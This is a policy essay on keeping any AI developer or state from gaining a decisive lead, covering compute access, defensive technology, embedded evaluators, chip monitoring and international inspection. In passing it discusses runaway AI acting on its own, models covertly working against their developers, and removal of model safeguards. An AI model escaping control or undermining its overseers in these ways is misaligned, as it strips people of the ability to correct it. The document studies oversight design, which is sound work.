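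**Shared access** means the leader lets others use its model without giving them the weights. Rivals can then use the model in their own research, which speeds up their work somewhat. Plan A would make the permitted models available to everyone in the world. But the leader can keep a better version for itself, or cut the others off when the stakes are highest.

**Shared compute** addresses the largest inequality. Fist and colleagues estimate that American companies have about ten times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, although the United States and its allies could produce 50 to 100 times as much as China. Chinese companies narrow the gap by buying chips legally, smuggling them, renting them through the cloud, and possibly having foreign factories make them for front companies. According to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's newest chips, which it rented in Thailand.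 Rented chips have the same weakness as shared access, because the owner can switch them off.

American policy is moving the other way. Fist and colleagues want to close these routes and extend the lead over China to more than two years, which would give the United States time to deal with the risks and more leverage in negotiations. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind under export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A long national lead doesn't have to produce a single dominant AI, as long as several American companies stay level with each other. But it would leave other countries relying on the American government to restrain whichever company came out ahead.

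### What happened when Anthropic held back Mythos

**Early access for defenders** makes use of the gap between models without closing it. The people who protect important systems get the strongest model first and fix what they can before attackers have anything as good.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it off general sale. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* later announced about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing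 to 200 organizations*. The countries named in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, such as Germany, India and Japan, are all friendly to the United States.

Finding flaws was much faster than repairing them. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious ones. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software and knew of 97 repairs, according to the company's count, quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). At the pace of those first seven weeks, repairing the other 1,499 would take about two years. The pace probably rose, since many reports were new, but the head start was short. Fist and colleagues expected Chinese organisations to have models of this strength by the end of 2026.

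Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* complains that Anthropic withheld the details and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. In CAISI's tests of related skills, Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building attacks but slightly behind it on a set of hacking puzzles.

Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. A head start therefore has to be long enough for defenders to find the flaws, fix them and install the fixes everywhere. Z.ai also gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3, but it planned to wait only about two weeks after announcing the model before publishing the weights.

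The partners also learned that they depended on Washington. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that American export controls made the next version, Mythos 5, unavailable. When the government lifted them, Anthropic restored access for "a set of US organizations". An ally that had built its defences on the model would have had no say in this.

### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* that people should speed up technologies that favour defence over attack. He called this "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. His historical example is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer and helped it govern itself. If hospitals, software and public debate were as hard to attack, an AI would gain less from being stronger than the others,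 and nobody would need to appoint a single trusted power to keep order.

In 2025 Buterin applied this to *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project in which one AI takes over. He objected that the leading AI's powers grow enormously in the story while everyone else's defences hardly change, even though everyone else would have AI too.

Critics doubt that defenders can keep pace. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Defensive tools can often be used for attack too, since a program that finds flaws to repair also finds flaws to exploit. Buterin himself wants a fallback as well as defence. In early 2025 he proposed that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two, in case they need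 more time.

### Where a weaker AI can hold out

In cyber defence, a small difference in ability can leave the defender vulnerable. Suppose a program has 200 serious flaws. The attacker's AI can find 190 of them, and the defender's AI can find 170 of those 190. After the defender repairs all 170, the attacker can still find the other 20, and one may be enough for a successful attack. Running the defender's AI for longer does not help it find flaws beyond its ability.

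The defender has other advantages, though. It can read its own source code, disconnect machines and watch for intruders. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, but that network had no active defenders. During a breach involving OpenAI, the model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which was well behind the frontier, to help protect itself. Fist and colleagues also want AI to translate old software into Rust, a programming language that rules out whole classes of flaws, so that no attacker, however skilled, could exploit them.

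Biology favours the attacker, according to Fist and colleagues. An attack mostly needs knowledge, which AI can supply, while a defence needs factories, stockpiles and equipment in buildings. But much of that equipment, such as respirators and air cleaners, works whoever designed the germ and however capable their AI is. Screening orders for synthetic DNA could prevent some attacks, and sequencing waste water could reveal others early. If infections double every five days, detecting an outbreak 30 days sooner means 64 times fewer cases at the start of the response. So to defend against biological attacks, the rest of the world needs these preparations more than it needs an AI equal to the attacker's.

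To defend against persuasion, Buterin expects people to use their own AIs to check what they read and warn them of manipulation. Plan A similarly hopes for AI forecasters whose past predictions anyone can check. A weaker AI might check claims well, because pointing out that a claim has no evidence is easier than inventing a persuasive one. This defence is the least tested of the four, and it would fail if most people got their AI adviser from the same company that was trying to persuade them, or if the stronger AI could persuade the adviser.

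In military force, numbers can make up for quality. Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat from the First World War, puts a force's strength at

quality × number².

Under Lanchester's square law, a side with three times as many drones can match an opponent whose drones are up to nine times as effective. The law assumes that every weapon can fire at every other, which real battles only approximate, but it explains why an AI company with brilliant designs and few factories would struggle against the world's armies. Nuclear weapons favour the weaker side even more, as long as some of them survive a first strike. The danger grows if the leader also gets ahead in production.

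### When one economy grows faster

*Introducing Plan A* gives an example. AI makes the American economy grow by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. From an equal start, the ratio after *n* years is

((1 + 1.5) / (1 + 1.0))^*n* = 1.25^*n*,

which comes to 9.3 after ten years. The table compares this with smaller differences.

| Growth rates | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
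|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 2% | 1.01 times as large | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 150% and 140% | 1.04 | 1.23 | 1.50 |
| 150% and 100% | 1.25 | 3.05 | 9.31 |

Countries can ignore a one-percentage-point difference in growth for decades at ordinary growth rates. At the growth rates considered here, the faster-growing economy becomes twice as large as the slower one in about three years. Under Lanchester's square law, an army nine times as large as its opponent could win even if the opponent's weapons were up to 81 times as good.

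A late start does less lasting damage than slower growth. If China also grew by 150% a year but started eight months later, the American economy would be about 1.8 times as large, and that ratio would stay the same. Agreements meant to keep rivals level should therefore focus more on growth rates than on the current gap. Correcting the difference afterwards is expensive. To make the two economies in the example equal again at the end of each year, the faster-growing one would have to hand over a tenth of everything it had.

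Plan A would instead confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor, and give other countries data centres and a share of the new wealth. That would be hard to negotiate, since each government would be limiting its own prosperity. A larger economy does not by itself give a country control over others. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's at market exchange rates, but Russia's nuclear weapons still keep the United States from imposing its will on it. A ninefold lead would become decisive if the leading country used it to build a defence against nuclear weapons.

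### The price of wider access

Wider access gives more people the means to do harm. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building attacks, and anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. If each of 200 vetted organisations has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 18%. If 100,000 people download the model and each has a 0.01% chance, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 100%.

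Publishing a frontier model would let many more people use it for crime, but it would add only a few potential runaways, because a runaway also needs a great many chips. Those few would still be a serious threat, since a government with a million hidden chips could use the model to skip months of research.

Supporters of shared access reply that people can use a model without having its weights. Claude Fable 5.2, which is sold to the public, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with safeguards that block dangerous uses. Vetted security teams and biologists can apply for the version with fewer limits. Anthropic can monitor users and cut off anyone who abuses the model. But users still depend on Anthropic and the American government for access. Running sealed copies in several countries, under joint control, would make it harder for one government to cut everyone off, but it would also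 create more places where someone could steal the weights. The arrangement would also have to cover internal models, because otherwise the leader could share everything it sells and still pull ahead.

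## Who would run the monitoring and the response

Whoever operates the chip registers, workload checks and power switches needs access to the evidence, and somebody with authority has to act on it, though these need not be the same body. Restraining a developer or a state is harder than restraining an AI acting on its own. The candidates for these roles would probably agree faster about the AI, since no company or government would gain by protecting it.

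| Operator | What it can see | What it can compel | How fast it can act | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival companies | Each other's released models, prices and hiring | Nothing | Hours to raise an alarm | Shareholders |
| Independent auditors | What the company shows them | Nothing, though they can publish or leave | Weeks to months | Their boards and funders |
| Cloud companies | Who rents which chips, and for how long | They can end the service | Hours | Shareholders and governments |
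| Chip makers | Who buys new chips | They can refuse to sell | Months | Shareholders and governments |
| National agencies | What the law lets them demand at home | Orders, fines, shutdowns | Days, if the law is in place | Their own government |
| A US-China arrangement | What each side agrees to show | Little without the other's consent, short of threats | Hours to talk, days or weeks for agreed steps | Two governments |
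| An international agency | What member states agree to show | Usually nothing by itself | Months to years, on the nuclear record | Its member states |

Rival companies would understand the evidence best, but they rarely see it, and they could gain from making a false accusation. If they agreed among themselves to slow down, they might break competition law.

Cloud companies have the most direct power of any private operator, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from them. But Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, so each would hurt its own investment by cutting off the company it backs. Cloud companies are therefore more useful for keeping records and carrying out orders than for judging whether a customer has gone too far.

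### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to see little more than a finished model. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published (METR, 2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before its release. For example, tests of the final version could not have caught the breach of Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development.

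In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work on these terms. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions. If a redaction removes something important to a finding, METR may say so.

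OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, whose terms vary:

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Four months; needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
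| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can publish nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff, decides on each request for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), bar OpenAI from asking for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

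OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The choice of subjects is a bigger limitation for noticing that one AI is pulling decisively ahead. All four assessments examine whether models behave well and whether safeguards work, and none measures how much AI is speeding up OpenAI's research. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would also hide findings about the models most likely to put a company ahead.

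METR measured the speed of research at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. It took no payment from the company but accepted free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. Despite those ties, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had crossed its warning threshold, but the disagreement did not oblige Anthropic to do anything. Unlike a bank supervisor, METR has no regulator behind it that can fine or close the company, so it can only publish its findings or quit.

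Funding is another weak point. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building this capacity. METR, by comparison, has raised about $71 million in commitments. A levy on all large developers, paid into a common fund, would make it harder for any one company to punish an evaluator for unfavorable findings.

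An auditor that works at several companies can compare them. METR is now inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on private information from several developers. METR might therefore be the first outsider to notice one company pulling away. But each company approved what the report could disclose about it, so METR might not be free to tell the others. The companies could agree in advance that the auditor may always publish one number, such as the gap in months between the best internal models. Rivals would then know when to worry without learning the leader's methods.

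### What governments can already do

A government can restrict access to AI models quickly. In June 2026 the American government made two of the country's most capable models unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, adds that the administration had effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. No private operator could have done this to both companies. But these measures only limited who could use the models, and a developer can race ahead without outside customers, so a government would also have to restrict what the company does with a model internally.

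The American and British institutes, CAISI and AISI, mainly test models. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes making CAISI the main federal body for frontier AI safety, with tasks that would include measuring recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the proposed duties form a sequence, and that the most important ones depend on steps OpenAI leaves out. In the European Union, the Commission alone enforces the rules for AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the law's definition of a serious incident fits models badly, so a company might not have to report an incident that caused no physical damage. The Commission has tried to fix part of this by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

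Several American proposals would give a national agency better information. ARI wants developers to report confidentially every quarter on how far they have automated AI research, and to report any major change within four business days. The four-day rule matters more, because a 13-week quarter is longer than the ten-week response window in the earlier example, whereas four business days would use up less than a tenth of it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would place independent examiners inside the companies, as the Pentagon stations staff in its contractors' factories, and impose legal consequences on companies that hide known risks. *Radical Optionality* recommends protecting employees who report dangers to the government and creating secure channels for governments to share what they learn.

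A national agency is the most practical way to restrain a company, but it is poorly placed to restrain its own government. If the American government decided to race for the lead in AI, CAISI would answer to the people who had made that decision, and other countries would have no reason to trust its reports.

### Talks and declarations

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. Their trade negotiators discussed it in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Days later, during President Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical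 except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the dialogue had started.

Exchanging views falls far short of inspection. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the summit as short on breakthroughs and notes that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said AI must develop under human control. The incident channel would be most useful against an AI acting on its own, because both governments would want to know where it was. It could also help them clear up a false alarm before either retaliated. It would not reveal a secret race, because a government engaged in one would be very unlikely to report it.

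Signatories of broader declarations commit to less. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among them, but the United States, China, Google and Meta were not. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

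### The nuclear model

Most designs for an international AI agency start from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA relies on others to enforce its findings. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 countries, which can declare a state in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

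This division makes inspections easier to accept, because a state can let inspectors in without giving them power over it. It is also slow. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites. The board declared Iran in breach in September 2005, and the Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. That took more than four years, or about twenty ten-week response windows. For AI, the veto would be a bigger problem than the delay, since the United States and China are both permanent members.

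Belfield offers the most complete design on the nuclear pattern, with four institutions that build on one another:

1. National regulators require companies to assess the risks before a large training run, protect their models against theft, report how their data centres are used and pass independent tests before release.
2. An International AI Agency harmonises these national rules and checks that countries enforce them. It would grow out of the existing network of AI safety institutes, and would share the benefits of AI as well as inspecting it.
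3. A Secure Chips Agreement lets countries import advanced chips only if the agency has certified their national rules.
4. The United States and its allies carry out frontier training in a joint public-private project.

Access to chips is the incentive at every stage. A company that refuses inspection gets none, and neither does a country that fails certification. This would work well on most of the world, but less well on the two most likely racers, the United States and China. The United States and its allies control the supply of the best chips, so nobody else could cut them off, and China increasingly makes its own. Belfield argues that a joint allied project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single company or state. However, China might see it as exactly the runaway that the other three institutions are supposed to prevent. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries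 to the project's last phase.

Other designs differ in what they try to control. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, focus on how frontier AI is developed and deployed, a process they think governments can constrain in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare three kinds of regime: one that keeps the technology from spreading, one that verifies what each country does with it, and an international monopoly. They conclude it is too soon to tell which is most feasible.

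Whether an inspectorate needs any power to punish depends on what states want. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back than race as long as the other does the same. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each side, racing alone 3, a race between both 1, and holding back alone 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, it does better to hold back when

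4*p* > 3*p* + (1 − *p*),

which means whenever *p* is above ½. Inspectors then only have to make restraint more likely than not, and they need no power to punish. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where racing alone pays best, no amount of reassurance is enough.

Katzke and Futerman give three reasons why winning the race would be worth less than it seems: the race could start a war, the winner could lose control of its AI, and whoever controlled the AI could overthrow democracy at home. A government that discounts these dangers still faces a prisoner's dilemma. They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which would help with verification. That assumption looks weaker now that companies sell versions of the same models they use for research.

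### Who decides what the evidence means

After an inspection, somebody has to decide whether the evidence is serious enough to require a response. Anthropic's own threshold shows how much room this leaves for judgment. In August the company publicly denied having doubled its pace, but the private version of its report, quoted by Brinsa, added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's later estimate was consistent with either answer. A developer that has to act only once it concludes that it has crossed a line can keep concluding that it hasn't. A rule requiring the developer to act unless it could show an outside body that it was still below the line would have triggered action in August on the same evidence.

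Governments can explain evidence away too. The AI Futures Project's own list of ways Plan A might fail includes three in which the monitoring works: regulators defer to the companies they oversee, officials approve a risky project because they want it to succeed, or a leader races ahead and dares the others to respond.

Plan A has no fixed procedure for settling disputes between governments, so the AI Futures Project's critic calls it only half a deal. The critic argues that a real agreement narrows what the parties can bargain over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure is meant to do. With only two main parties there is no tiebreaker, and neither would want other countries to act as one. The critic adds that nuclear deterrence could rely on radar to detect missiles in flight, whereas a warning about AI would be more like a panel of quarrelling experts deciding whether anyone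 had launched. The project replies that it considered adding more structure, decided against it, and would adopt a better procedure if anyone proposed one.

Suppose five parties judge the same alarm independently and then vote on whether it is real. Each recognises a real runaway 80% of the time and mistakes a false alarm for a real one 10% of the time.

| Votes needed to act | Acts on a real runaway | Acts on a false alarm |
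|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 41% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.001% |

A simple majority rule catches far more runaways than a unanimity rule and still makes few mistakes. If the accused is one of the five voters and always votes no, a majority rule still catches 82% of real cases, but a unanimity rule catches none. The real figures would be worse, because allies tend to vote together and the parties would all see the same evidence.

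The parties could also require more votes for more drastic steps. Any one of them could order a week's pause at a monitored site, which would do little harm, and the pause would end unless a majority voted to extend it. Using force would require more votes than cutting power. The parties could then respond as quickly as a single decision-maker, without letting any one party do lasting damage. To prevent harassment, a party that ordered several unjustified pauses could temporarily lose the right to order them.

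A veto is less harmful if it blocks the dangerous activity instead of the response. On the Security Council, a veto protects the accused by blocking the response. If large data centres needed fresh permission from both the United States and China every month, either government could shut down the other's data centres by withholding it. But either could also threaten the other's economy to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute, so a neutral body might have to grant short extensions while the two sides argued.

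### When the monitor becomes the danger

An inspectorate strong enough to stop any AI project could become the dominant power itself. If ten developers each had secret discoveries worth three months of progress, and none overlapped, inspectors who read them all would have 30 months' worth. That is more than the 24 months that made the leader unstoppable in the first example. Real discoveries would overlap, and the inspectorate would still need chips, but it might also be able to switch off everyone else's. Thieves could also find all the developers' secrets in one place. Attackers have already stolen a key to public models from METR and probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

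Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known argument for accepting such a danger. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have not drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If anyone could have built a nuclear bomb from household materials, only prevention could have saved cities, because punishment would have come too late. Bostrom therefore imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears cameras and microphones, computers watch the recordings, and officers step in before anyone can do harm.

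Bostrom does not go so far as to recommend such a system. Nobody knows whether there is a technology that would by default destroy the civilization that invents it, and the system could keep a tyrant in power permanently. Even people who build it with good intentions create that risk, because somebody else may take it over later.

The argument supports a much narrower kind of monitoring for AI, at least for now. Bostrom distinguishes technologies that let any individual cause a catastrophe from those that tempt a few powerful actors to do so. AI is the second kind as long as pulling decisively ahead takes enormous numbers of chips. The remedy is then to restrain a few governments and companies, and a monitor can watch data centres rather than individuals. If algorithms improve until a home computer is enough, the case for watching everyone becomes stronger, as does the case for acting before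 that happens.

Watching data centres could still reveal a lot about people, because so much of what they do passes through AI. Plan A's critic objects that the plan's optical taps would give governments physical access to nearly all of this traffic. The plan's upper limits allow 100,000 H100-equivalents for services that keep no record of conversations and 100 billion for services that do, so at full size only about a millionth of the capacity would be fully private. The AI Futures Project answers that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that surveillance would be worse without the plan. Cankaya's design, in which only hashes leave the building, would also reduce the danger if governments built it that way. Another participant in the same discussion doubts that they would, because the governments that sign such a deal could always prefer a version that leaves them more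 power.

Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that control over American AI policy is already moving from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies, while officials restrict the strongest models to trusted partners. Agencies used to secrecy would be good at finding hidden projects but hard for anyone else to check.

Bostrom suggests building safeguards into the monitoring system so that it works only with permission from several independent parties and shows each official only what a particular decision requires. The voting table shows how much requiring several permissions could help. If five parties each hold a key and each has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the system has a 41% chance of falling into the wrong hands when any one of them can operate it, but less than a 1% chance when three must agree. This works only if the keyholders are independent of each other, which five agencies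 of one government are not.

A narrow mandate limits what even a corrupt majority could do. It could bar the inspectorate from training its own models and from inspecting anything below a set number of chips, and it could lapse every few years unless members renewed it. The inspectorate's staff should not be able to carry one developer's secrets to another. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already includes rules on conflicts of interest and cool-off periods, which an international body could extend to every inspector.

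Mutual vetoes would stop the United States and China from turning the system against each other. They would not protect other countries, or the two countries' own citizens, if the two governments agreed to use it together. Public logs are the main protection against that. The inspectorate could publish a hash of every request, vote and shutdown order immediately, and the full text after a few months, so that nobody could rewrite the record unnoticed. Countries outside the arrangement would also need their own inspectors present, because orders could be given without being logged.
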